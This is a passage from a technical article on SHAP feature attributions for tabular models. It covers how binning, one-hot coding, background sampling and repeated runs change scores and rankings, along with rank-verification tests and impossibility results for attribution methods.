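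For some trees, the stored counts are enough to compute marginal scores. CatBoost, another library, builds trees that apply the same test to every input at a given level, so their leaves match the cells of the grid. Filom and colleagues use this to compute the exact marginal scores for the whole training set without a separate background sample. The three-leaf tree in the example doesn't store enough for this, because it records that half of the rows have a low $x_1$ but not how many of those have a high $x_2$.

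For other trees, marginal scores require background rows, preferably many. Even with many rows, the average includes unrealistic combinations of feature values, which a tree assigns to a leaf like any other input.

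## Binning a continuous feature before explaining it

A tree's training algorithm chooses where to cut a continuous feature, but analysts often make their own cuts before they train or explain a model, for example by recording an age of 37 as "30 to 39". This is called binning, and it is very common in medicine. Ma, Dhiman and colleagues (2023), in *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, reviewed 118 studies from July 2020. Researchers had binned at least one continuous predictor in 67 of them, and 40 of those 67 used only two groups. No reason was given in 56 of the 67. In one study, the researchers said they binned because people can't do the calculation in their heads with exact values.

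There are better reasons to bin a feature. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)*, a guide for users of a large health study, mentions that ranges are easy to communicate, allow comparison with earlier studies and can match the stages of a disease. Binning can also protect privacy, because an age range identifies a person less easily than an exact age. However, the NAKO guide warns that binning loses information and creates artificial jumps at the cut-offs.

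Another reason to bin is that it gives conditional SHAP matching rows, which exact values lack. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) splits each feature into ten ranges with about the same number of rows in each. Matches still run out as the coalition grows, since three known features already give 1,000 combinations of ranges.

### A different input and a different background

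In the running example, suppose an analyst splits $x_1$ at 0.5 and replaces every value with the midpoint of its bin, 0.25 or 0.75. The model is still $x_1\cdot x_2$, but the value being explained changes from 0.9 to 0.75. The background values change too, although their average is still 0.5.

| Known features | Exact $x_1$ | Binned $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.45 | 0.375 |
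| $x_2$ only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| both | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 0.26 | 0.1625 |
| Score of $x_2$ | 0.21 | 0.1875 |

The ranking reverses. The score of $x_2$ also falls, even though $x_2$ did not change, because the two features interact. Both columns of scores add up correctly, but the scores in the second column are for a prediction of 0.60 instead of 0.72.

Using more ranges usually helps, but not at every point:

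| Equal ranges for $x_1$ | 0.9 becomes | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.1625 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.2167 | 0.2000 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.2438 | 0.2063 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.2600 | 0.2100 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.2925 | 0.2175 |

Five ranges give the exact scores because 0.9 happens to be the midpoint of the top range. With ten ranges, 0.9 lies on a boundary. If it falls in the top range, it becomes that range's midpoint, 0.95, and the score of $x_1$ is less accurate than with four ranges.

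Binning can also make a feature look more important. With two ranges, an $x_1$ of 0.55 becomes 0.75, and its score rises from 0.0325 to 0.1625. These errors cancel when absolute scores are averaged over the whole population. The average for $x_1$ is 0.125 both with exact values and with two ranges, so a chart of average importance would not show that individual scores had changed.

Binning, like using cluster centres, can shift the background average when the model is curved. For $x_1^2\cdot x_2$, binning lowers the background average of $x_1^2$ from 0.333 to 0.3125, which would change the scores even for someone whose value was already at a bin's midpoint.

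Binning changes the scores because it loses detail, not because it changes the scale. Amoukou and colleagues prove that conditional scores stay the same under a smooth, reversible rescaling, such as replacing income with its logarithm, if the model is rewritten to give the same predictions. The same is true of marginal SHAP. But binning is not reversible, because 0.55 and 0.9 both become 0.75.

### One column for each range

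Many models take ranges as one-hot columns, with one column per range that is 1 if the value is in that range and 0 otherwise. If age is split into ten ranges, it becomes ten players in the Shapley calculation instead of one.

Suppose $x_1$ becomes two columns, "low" and "high". The model predicts $0.25\cdot x_2$ if "low" is 1, $0.75\cdot x_2$ if "low" is 0 and "high" is 1, and 0 if both are 0. The last case never occurs in real data, so the predictions are the same as with midpoints. But marginal SHAP fills in each absent column separately, so it also evaluates the model on inputs where both columns are 0 or both are 1.

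At the usual explained point, "low" gets 0.050, "high" gets 0.131 and $x_2$ gets 0.169. The two columns for $x_1$ add up to 0.181, compared with 0.1625 when $x_1$ is one player. That total puts $x_1$ ahead of $x_2$ again, although the binned model makes the same prediction as the original model for every real input.

Adding up the columns works for some models. If the model were written as $0.25\cdot\text{low}\cdot x_2+0.75\cdot\text{high}\cdot x_2$, the columns would get −0.081 and 0.244, which add up to 0.1625. Whether adding them works therefore depends on the model's output for impossible inputs.

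Amoukou and colleagues call the common practice of adding up the SHAP values of a feature's columns generally unjustified. They prove that for conditional SHAP, treating all the columns of a feature as one player gives the score of the original feature. They compared the two approaches on census data, using a random forest with four categorical features, and the approaches ranked the features differently for 10% of 5,000 people.

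*groupShapley* (2021) recommends the same grouping. Hwang, Lee and colleagues instead combine the coding step and the trained model into one function and explain that function, so each original feature is one player with one score. For marginal SHAP, this also removes the impossible inputs within a feature, because every value comes from a real row before the software converts it into columns.

### Retraining the model or keeping it fixed

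An analyst can bin the data and train a new model on the ranges, or keep a model trained on exact values and bin only what goes into the explanation. The first approach changes the model as well as the inputs. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested both with US census survey data from Virginia. They trained boosted trees with XGBoost to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, using data on 46,144 people with eight features, and whether someone had public health insurance, using data on 25,524 people with 16 features. They binned age into ranges with either equal widths or equal numbers of people.

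In the retraining experiments, Hwang and colleagues trained a new income model for each set of ranges and compared its explanations with those of the model trained on exact ages. Age had a lower average importance with few ranges, and its importance rose as they added more. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the feature ranking. When age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. These shifts combine the effects of binning and of using a different model, which may have learned to rely on other features for information the age ranges no longer provide.

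In Hwang and colleagues' best-known case, age had the highest score, 0.99, for one person in the income data. They then divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width and represented each range by its median age. The trained model stayed the same, but age's score fell to 0.37 and it dropped to fifth place. They warn that someone could exploit this sensitivity to hide a model's reliance on age or race.

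### Why a frozen model still gets a new input

Patel (2026) proves in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that, for KernelSHAP, keeping the model fixed does not isolate the effect of binning on the explanation. Let $q$ be the function that replaces the age in any input with the midpoint of its bin and leaves the other features unchanged. The software explains the combined model $f(q(\cdot))$, so it takes known values from the person $x$ and absent values from a background row $b$, bins the mixed input and passes the result to $f$.

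If age is known, the mixed input contains the person's age, and binning replaces it with the midpoint for that person. If age is absent, the mixed input contains the background row's age, and binning replaces it with the midpoint for that row. Binning both inputs before mixing them gives the same result:

$$q\big(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}\big)=\big(q(x)_S,\,q(b)_{\bar S}\big).$$

If we apply $f$ to both sides and average over the background rows, every coalition has the same value either way. The scores are therefore identical too, even when they are estimated from a sample of coalitions, as long as both calculations use the same sample. Patel checked this for 12 people under two binning schemes and found a difference of exactly zero.

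In the running example, if only $x_1$ is known and the background row is (0.2, 0.6), mixing first gives (0.9, 0.6), which binning turns into (0.75, 0.6). Binning first turns the explained point into (0.75, 0.8) and the background row into (0.25, 0.6), and mixing them also gives (0.75, 0.6).

The proof requires that the range depend on age alone. If the cut-offs differed for men and women, a mixed input could contain one person's age and another's sex, and the two calculations could disagree.

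After binning, the software explains what the model would predict for a person of a slightly different age, compared with background people whose ages have also changed, so this is not a second explanation of the same case. Patel's experiment makes both changes at once. Explaining the binned person against the original background would separate them.

### Measuring the change against the explainer's own noise

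Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on UCI Adult, an older census data set, to predict incomes above $50,000, and then froze it. The model took 12 features as input and did the one-hot coding internally. For 120 people held out of training, Patel compared explanations based on exact ages with those based on 3, 5 or 10 age ranges, which had either equal widths or equal numbers of people.

KernelSHAP sampled 1,500 coalitions, so its scores vary even when nothing about the input changes. Patel measured this noise by repeating the explanations for exact ages with different random draws. The median change in the age score was 0.00036. These are the results of binning, with changes in units of predicted probability:

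| Age ranges | Median change in age score | Multiple of the noise | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.8% |

The change exceeded the noise in all six conditions, so random coalition draws cannot explain it. But the multiples depend on how many coalitions are sampled. With all 4,096, the noise would be zero and the multiples infinite. The noise also seems to exclude the error from using only 40 background rows, since Patel attributes the noise to the sampled coalitions. The second column is therefore a better guide to practical importance. A change of 0.0215 is about two percentage points of predicted probability, which could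 matter in an explanation, while 0.0009 is less than a tenth of a point.

Replacing exact ages with ranges barely reduced the forest's overall accuracy. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by their chance of a high income, was 0.914 with exact ages and at least 0.910 with ranges. But depending on the condition, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class while the change in their age score was larger than 95% of the noise measurements.

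Part of the reason is that the class changes only when the probability crosses a threshold. But a score can change even if the prediction stays exactly the same. In the running example at (0.9, 0), the prediction is 0 with or without binning, because $x_2$ is 0. Splitting $x_1$ at 0.5 still lowers its score from 0.10 to 0.0625, because SHAP also uses predictions in which $x_2$ is absent. In the forest, people with larger changes in predicted probability tended to have larger changes in their age scores, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.76. An analyst who checks only whether binning changed the predictions may therefore miss changes in the explanations.

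Patel ran the same test with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to predictions for similar inputs. Binning changed LIME's age coefficient by more than its noise in only two of the six conditions. But LIME's noise was about five times as large as KernelSHAP's, relative to the total size of each method's scores, so this result doesn't make LIME the safer choice.

Patel also trained a second forest on binned ages. For 60 people, the change in the age score, as a share of all scores, was roughly twice as large as in the frozen forest with five ranges. This is consistent with retraining adding its own effect, but one retrained forest is little evidence of how large that effect usually is.

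### Why one study found large rank changes and the other did not

Patel compared the rankings of all 12 features before and after binning. The median rank correlation was at least 0.979 in every condition (1 means an identical order), and the median person kept the same top three features. These results seem hard to reconcile with shifts of up to 20 places.

Much of the difference comes from the design of the studies. The 20-place shifts occurred with retrained models, while Patel's forest was frozen. The lists also differ in length, and the largest possible shift in Patel's is 11 places. No feature can move 20 places in a list of eight, so Hwang and colleagues must have ranked one-hot columns separately. The income task comes from *Retiring Adult* (2021), whose features include occupation and place of birth, both with many codes. If dozens of columns have scores close to zero, a small change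 in the age score can move age past many of them.

The measures also differ. A correlation over the whole list changes little when one feature moves. With 12 features, moving age by two places and leaving the others in order gives a correlation of 0.979, the same as Patel's lowest median. A fall from first place to fifth would still give 0.930. With three ranges of equal width, age moved by at least one place for 80% of people. The median also describes a typical person, whereas the 20-place shifts are the extreme cases among thousands of people.

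These differences do not fully explain the case in which a person's age score fell from first place to fifth, because that model was fixed too and the age ranges were narrow. If ages ran from 17 to 94, each of the 12 equal ranges would cover about six years, slightly less than each range in Patel's condition with ten equal ranges, where the median shift in age's rank was zero.

The type of model may be responsible. A boosted-tree model's output can jump at a threshold inside a range, while averaging 200 separately grown trees tends to smooth such jumps. The scale of the scores may also matter. Hwang and colleagues read a positive sum of scores as a positive decision, which suggests the scores are in log-odds, and when a probability is near 0 or 1, a large change in log-odds can be a tiny change in probability. This person may also be unusual, which is hard to tell because Hwang and colleagues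 summarise their other fixed-model tests mainly by average ranks. To find out, someone would have to apply the same ranges to both kinds of model on the same data, score each original feature once, and report the whole distribution of rank changes.

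## How much the scores and rankings change between runs

Two explanations of the same prediction can differ even if nobody changes the model, the input or the settings, because the software draws new background rows, and sometimes new coalitions, on every run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant from the German Credit data whom a neural network rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. In one run, the three features with the largest scores were the credit amount, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. These are the results of five runs for this applicant:

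| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

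No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This is an extreme case, though. For the median applicant in the same data, three features ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

### Measuring the disagreement

Hwang and colleagues used four data sets: German Credit (988 people, 16 features), Diabetes (392 people, 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people, 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 people, 10 features). They trained a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a simple neural network and an FT-Transformer on each data set. The FT-Transformer applies the neural-network design used in language models to tables. They explained each held-out person's prediction five times with 100 background rows, which gives ten pairs of runs per person.

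The experiments used separate random seeds for the model and the explainer, to distinguish the variation each one causes. One set kept the trained model and changed the explainer's seed, and the other retrained the model with new seeds and kept the explainer's setting. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new explainer seed did on the two small data sets, and less on the two large ones.

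Two of the three measures used to compare each pair of runs are the Euclidean distance and the top-three distance. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two runs' scores. The top-three distance ignores order and is the share of features in either run's top three that appear in only one of them. It is 0 if the sets are the same, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do.

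The third measure, rank-biased overlap, compares the whole ranking but gives more weight to the top. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of features that two lists have in common in their first $\ell$ places. With $d$ features and $p=1-1/d$, the overlap is

$$(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^d.$$

The distance is 1 minus this number. With ten features, swapping the first two gives a distance of 0.1, while swapping the last two gives about 0.005.

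To judge whether a distance is large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with distances between randomly generated explanations. For the Euclidean distance, they split a total score of 0.4 among the features at random (using a Dirichlet distribution), with 60% to 80% going on average to the top third of features. For the rankings, they used the Mallows model, which randomly reorders a common ranking. The model multiplies a ranking's probability by a factor $q$ for each pair of features whose order is reversed, and they set $q$ to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. The threshold for each measure is the lowest typical distance under any of these settings.

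### Small distances and different rankings

These results are for the FT-Transformer with the trained model held fixed. The last column is for kernel thinning, which picks background rows that together resemble the whole dataset.

| Data set | Euclidean distance above threshold | Top-three distance above threshold | Different leading feature, random rows | Different leading feature, thinned rows |
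|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0% | 28% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 30% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| ACS Income | 0% | 24% | not given | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0% | 49% | 42.9% | 32.0% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the Euclidean distance can create an illusion of stability. They are right about the rankings, but the contrast between 0% and 49% depends heavily on the thresholds. For ten features, their formula gives a Euclidean threshold of about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, scores from random backgrounds were only 0.006 to 0.010 away, on average, from those computed with the full training data, so almost no pair of runs could have exceeded the threshold.

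The top-three threshold for German Credit is 0.298, and the smallest possible change in a top three gives a distance of 0.5, so every change exceeds the threshold. Two rankings drawn from the Mallows model with $q=0.3$ have different top threes about 57% of the time, so even the 49% on Give Me Some Credit is less disagreement than the reference model produces. The percentages are more useful as plain frequencies. On Give Me Some Credit, at least one feature in the top three changed in about half of the comparisons.

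The leading-feature figures don't depend on a threshold, and they vary widely between datasets. On German Credit and Diabetes, the leading feature usually stayed the same, and most changes happened lower in the ranking. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in at least one of the five runs for 67.7% of people with random rows and 62.0% with thinned rows.

KernelSHAP evaluated up to 1,024 coalitions, which covers all of them for up to ten features. On three of the four data sets, runs that explain the same model should therefore differ only because of the background rows. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, and the explainer's seed did not fully control which ones the software drew, so its results mix error from sampling background rows with error from sampling coalitions.

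### Why close scores change places

In the running example with 100 background rows, each score has a standard error of about 0.02, and each run has a 7.5% chance of ranking the two features in the wrong order. Two runs disagree if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.075 × 0.925 ≈ 14% of the time. Among five runs, the chance of any disagreement is 32%. A shift of a few hundredths is small compared with a score of 0.26, but similar to the gap of 0.05 between the features.

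Ranking by absolute size, as Hwang and colleagues do, can make scores of opposite sign nearly tie. At the point (0.9, 0.3), the exact scores are 0.16 for $x_1$ and −0.14 for $x_2$. Sampling almost never changes their order as signed numbers, but their absolute values differ by only 0.02, and with 100 random rows $x_2$ ranks above $x_1$ about 18% of the time.

A confident prediction doesn't prevent this, because a prediction is confident when it is far from 50%, while the scores add up to its difference from the average prediction. In Give Me Some Credit, 6.7% of people had serious payment problems. If the average predicted risk is also 6.7%, the scores for someone with a predicted risk of 2% add up to −0.047, spread over ten features. Unless large positive and negative scores cancel, many of the gaps between the scores must be tiny.

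Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) and uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they were less stable for confident predictions with several kinds of model. They suggest that small gaps between scores are the reason, though they did not measure the gaps for individual people.

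### Larger backgrounds and steadier ones

Rankings become more stable with more background rows, but slowly. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of FT-Transformer comparisons in which the top three features differed fell from 49% with 100 random rows to 19% with 1,600. Using sixteen times as many rows should cut the background error to a quarter, but the remaining error can still change the order of features with very close scores.

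For a stronger test on the small data sets, every run used the full training set as the background. On Diabetes, the disagreement then fell to zero after rounding. On German Credit, the top three features still differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the two kinds of neural network. The German Credit runs all used the same 790 rows, so the remaining disagreement must come from the sampled coalitions.

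K-means backgrounds gave scores that varied less between runs but were further from the full-data scores, and they often changed the ranking too. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison, because for some neural networks the sampled and full-data runs did not reproduce exactly the same prediction. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features with k-means backgrounds differed from the full-data top three in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows and 16% for thinned rows. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when every run uses nearly the same unrepresentative background.

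Conditional SHAP also varies between runs. On the Diabetes dataset, Hwang and colleagues estimated it with conditional inference trees and 1,000 random draws. For the FT-Transformer, the leading feature differed in 5.2% of comparisons, compared with 7.1% for marginal SHAP. For the simple network, the rates were 5.8% and 9.0%. The two methods used different amounts of sampling, so the lower rates for conditional SHAP may not be due to conditioning.

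The disagreement was much worse on a heart-disease data set with 278 features and 420 patients. KernelSHAP's feature selection kept ten features in each explanation, and two runs typically shared about five of them. The top three features differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons.

### Intervals and repeated runs

A reader who sees only one set of scores can't tell which of them would stay about the same in another run. One remedy is to print a confidence interval next to each score. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that the errors of KernelSHAP and of paired random orders approach a normal distribution as the number of samples grows, so an approximate 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

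Such an interval leaves out the background error, so it would have zero width if a user evaluated all four coalitions of the running example. Calculating the standard errors from the spread over 100 background rows instead gives 0.26 ± 0.04 and 0.21 ± 0.04 for a run that happens to produce the exact scores.

Those two intervals overlap, but overlap is a poor test of whether a ranking is reliable. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) makes this point about uncertainty in the values that a tree predicts at its leaves. One feature's lowest score and another's highest may come from different sets of leaf values, so the two may never occur together. A better test compares both features under the same leaf values. Similarly, if sampling makes two scores rise and fall together from run to run, their difference can be clear even though their intervals overlap.

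Repeating the whole explanation captures the variation from everything that is redrawn in each run, which can include the background rows, the coalitions and, with retraining, the model. This requires no theory and need not take long for one person. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 people in the Give Me Some Credit dataset on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. At that rate, five runs for a single applicant would take under a minute.

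Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting medians, ranges, ranks and how often each feature reaches the top three. They call the features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs a stable core, but offer this cut-off only as an illustration. Reporting all five scores would be more informative. In the first table, the feature "number of existing credits" scored about 0.004 in at least three runs and 0.084 in another, and a median or a standard error alone would not show this.

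### Testing whether a ranking is resolved

A ranking test checks whether the observed order could plausibly be due to sampling. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) develops such tests for SHAP. The procedure sorts the features by score and compares the top feature with every feature below it. If the top feature's score is clearly higher than all the others, the procedure tests the second feature against those below it, and so on. It stops at the first failure and reports how many ranks it has verified. A related test checks only whether the $K$ features with the highest observed scores belong in the top $K$, in any order.

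When some scores are much noisier than others, comparing only the top two isn't enough to verify which has the highest true value. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example with four precise scores and one very noisy one, which has the highest true value. The noisy score often falls below the top two by chance. The top score can then be clearly higher than the second without having the highest true value. In this example, a test that compares only those two and is meant to err 5% of the time errs at least 34.4% of the time.

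These tests assume that the errors in different scores are independent, which is not true if the scores share background rows. Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, removes that assumption and proves a rule that is easy to apply by hand. For every pair with one feature inside the top $K$ and one outside, the rule divides the difference in their scores by the standard error of that difference. If the smallest ratio is at least 1.96, the top $K$ is verified with an error rate of at most 5%. The cut-off is that of a two-sided test because the same data determine which features are in the top $K$.

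Suppose five runs with different background rows give an applicant these scores:

| Run | Income | Age | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The differences between the income and age scores in the five runs are 0.07, 0.01, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04, with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.031. Dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt5$ gives a standard error of 0.014, so the ratio of the average difference to its standard error is 3.6. For income and debt, the ratio is 5.3. Sood's rule assumes the standard errors are known, but here they are estimated from only five runs, so the t-distribution's cut-off of 2.78 is a sensible substitute. Both ratios exceed it.

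Age ranks above debt in four of the five runs, but the average difference between their scores is only 0.01 and the ratio is 1.3. Income therefore comes first, and the order of age and debt is unresolved. If the runs used the same model and drew their rows from the same table, they don't show how the scores or rankings would change if the model were retrained.

Goldwasser and Hooker tried their tests on neural networks for five data sets. They explained 30 inputs from each data set, running each of two estimators 50 times per input. They treated the most common ranking as the true one, and the error rate never exceeded the chosen limit. On German Credit, with a 5% limit, the median number of places verified in the ranking was one, and for more than a quarter of the inputs the test could not verify even the top feature. Those runs used the SHAP library's default number of coalitions, so using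 the default does not guarantee a ranking that the test can verify.

They also give a formula for the number of samples at which a gap should become significant. For independently sampled scores whose individual samples have standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, it is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{\phi_i-\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2).$$

If the scores share background rows, the variance of their difference should replace the sum in the second bracket. In the running example, that difference has a standard deviation of 0.348 and the gap is 0.05, so the formula gives about 190 rows. But the observed gap varies around 0.05, so the test passes only about half the time with that many rows. An 80% chance of passing requires about 380 rows.

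Adding samples until the test passes makes a false result more likely with each extra look at the data. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that allows repeated looks, but in their experiments it rarely settled the order of the top five features. StableSHAP discards the samples for an unresolved pair and draws a new, larger set for those two features. Clear cases need few samples. For one person in the census data, marital status led by so much that it needed only the initial 100.

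### Variation from the data and the fitted model

*φ-Table* (2025) notes that explanations can also vary with the fitted model and the cases being explained. A scientist who wants to know which genes matter for a disease, rather than why one model made one prediction, needs to account for that variation. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 gene measurements. Models fitted on three different training/test splits classified the test samples perfectly, but their three most important genes differed.

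RoSHAP resamples the data with replacement many times and refits the model each time. For each refitted model, it adds up the absolute SHAP scores of every feature over the cases left out of training. If $P_0$ is the share of refits in which a feature's total is zero, $m$ the median of its non-zero totals and $s$ the standard deviation of all its totals, the feature's importance is

$$(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}.$$

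The formula gives higher scores to features that contribute often, strongly and steadily. Among features that always contribute, one with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 24. Readers can't tell a weak, steady feature from a strong, variable one from the score alone, so it is better to report $P_0$, $m$ and $s$ as well.

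Xiang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried information about the outcome. Eight of those ten ranked in the top 12 with both 1,000 refits and ten refits, but the lowest ranked 85th with 1,000 refits and 317th with ten. A single SHAP run got the first four places right but gave the most informative feature a score of zero.

They also prove that a feature's total is approximately normal if many cases contribute to it independently and no small group of them dominates. A few refits can then be enough to estimate its spread. The condition fails on the leukaemia data, where a handful of samples dominate, so they used 500 refits there and estimated the distributions directly. RoSHAP covers the variation from resampling the data and refitting, but not from random choices during training, which Xiang and colleagues leave to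 future work. It ranks features for a whole data set, so a rejected applicant can't use it to find out whether income or age mattered more in their case.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for a feature's mean absolute or mean squared score over the population. The target is the score computed from the true average outcome for each combination of feature values, rather than from a particular trained model. Averaging a trained model's scores gives a biased estimate of this target, because the model's errors carry over into the scores. The method adds correction terms that remove most of this bias. The graph of the absolute value has a kink at zero, where the usual theory doesn't apply, so the method replaces the kink with a smooth curve that gets closer to it as the amount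 of data grows.

These intervals account for the limited data and the error in estimating the outcome. They describe a property of the population, so an auditor who needs to know how much a bank's existing model relies on income would have to explain that model instead.

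## What a SHAP score for a continuous feature does and does not tell you

Even a SHAP score computed without error, from the full distribution of the data and every coalition, can be zero for a feature that the prediction depends on. In the running example at the point (0.9, 0.5), the prediction is 0.45 and the exact marginal scores are 0.20 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. But the prediction rises with $x_2$ at a slope of 0.9, so raising $x_2$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the prediction from 0.45 to 0.54. The score for $x_2$ is zero because 0.5 is the average of $x_2$, and in this model fixing $x_2$ at its average does not change the expected prediction.

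### A comparison with the values a feature could have had

The score of $x_2$ in this model is $\tfrac12(x_2-0.5)(x_1+0.5)$, while the slope in $x_2$ is just $x_1$. These are the results for applicants who all have $x_1=0.9$:

| $x_2$ | Prediction | Score of $x_2$ | Slope in $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.35 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | −0.14 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.9 |
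| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

The sign of the score shows whether the applicant's $x_2$ is above or below average. It does not show the effect of raising $x_2$, which would increase the prediction for everyone in the table whose $x_2$ can go higher. Reading a positive score as "more would help" and a negative one as "more would hurt" is correct only for applicants with $x_2$ above 0.5. They make up half the population, so this reading is no more accurate than guessing at random.

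A feature's SHAP score also does not measure how much the prediction would change if the feature's value changed. At (0.9, 0.8), $x_2$ has a score of 0.21, but replacing 0.8 with the average of 0.5 lowers the prediction by 0.27. The other 0.06 comes from the score of $x_1$, which falls from 0.26 to 0.20 even though $x_1$ has not changed, because the two features share the credit for their interaction.

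### Why a single score cannot reveal local behaviour

The same mismatch occurs in many other models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about methods that have two properties, completeness (another name for efficiency) and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP is guaranteed to have linearity only when the features are independent.

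Models with one feature show how the proof works. Completeness then fixes the score as the prediction minus the average prediction, $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Let the feature be uniform between 0 and 1, let the explained value be 0.5, and join the listed predictions with straight lines:

| Model | Predictions at 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 | Average | Score at 0.5 | Slope at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.4, 0.6, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
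| B | 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1, 0.4, 0.6, 1 | 0.7 | −0.20 | 1 |
| E | 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 1 |
| F | 0, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.3 | 0.20 | −1 |

All six models predict 0.5 at the explained value. Models A, B and C have the same score, although one rises, one falls and one is flat. Models A, D and E are identical between 0.4 and 0.6 but have three different scores. Changing a model's predictions far from the explained value can change its average prediction, and therefore the score, even if the predictions nearby stay the same.

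The theorem assumes that the comparison data include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour under test with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. Then, for every such behaviour and every number, some model behaves that way near the explained point and has that number as the feature's SHAP score there.

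It follows that no rule can reliably tell two local behaviours apart from the scores. Suppose a rule has to decide whether the prediction rises or falls with the feature. Its specificity is the chance that it correctly recognises a rising model, and its sensitivity is the chance that it correctly recognises a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Models E and F have the same score, so the rule has to treat them alike. If it answers "falling" with probability $h$, it is right about F with probability $h$ and about E with probability $1-h$. Hence

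$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1,$$

and a coin flip already achieves 1.

More sampling wouldn't help the user tell model E from model F, because their exact scores are both 0.20. With a million background rows, both estimates would be very close to that value.

This is a worst-case result, and knowing something about the model can make the score more informative. If we know that the model is linear, for example, we can work out the slope from the score at any point where the feature differs from its average. For the models $ax^n-x$, explained at $x=1$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues state that the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases. This holds if the comparison values average zero. With $n=2$ and comparison values of 0.8 and −0.8 in equal shares, for instance, the signs differ for 31% of the models. But the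 condition printed with the result also allows a single comparison value of 0.8, for which the share is only 2%.

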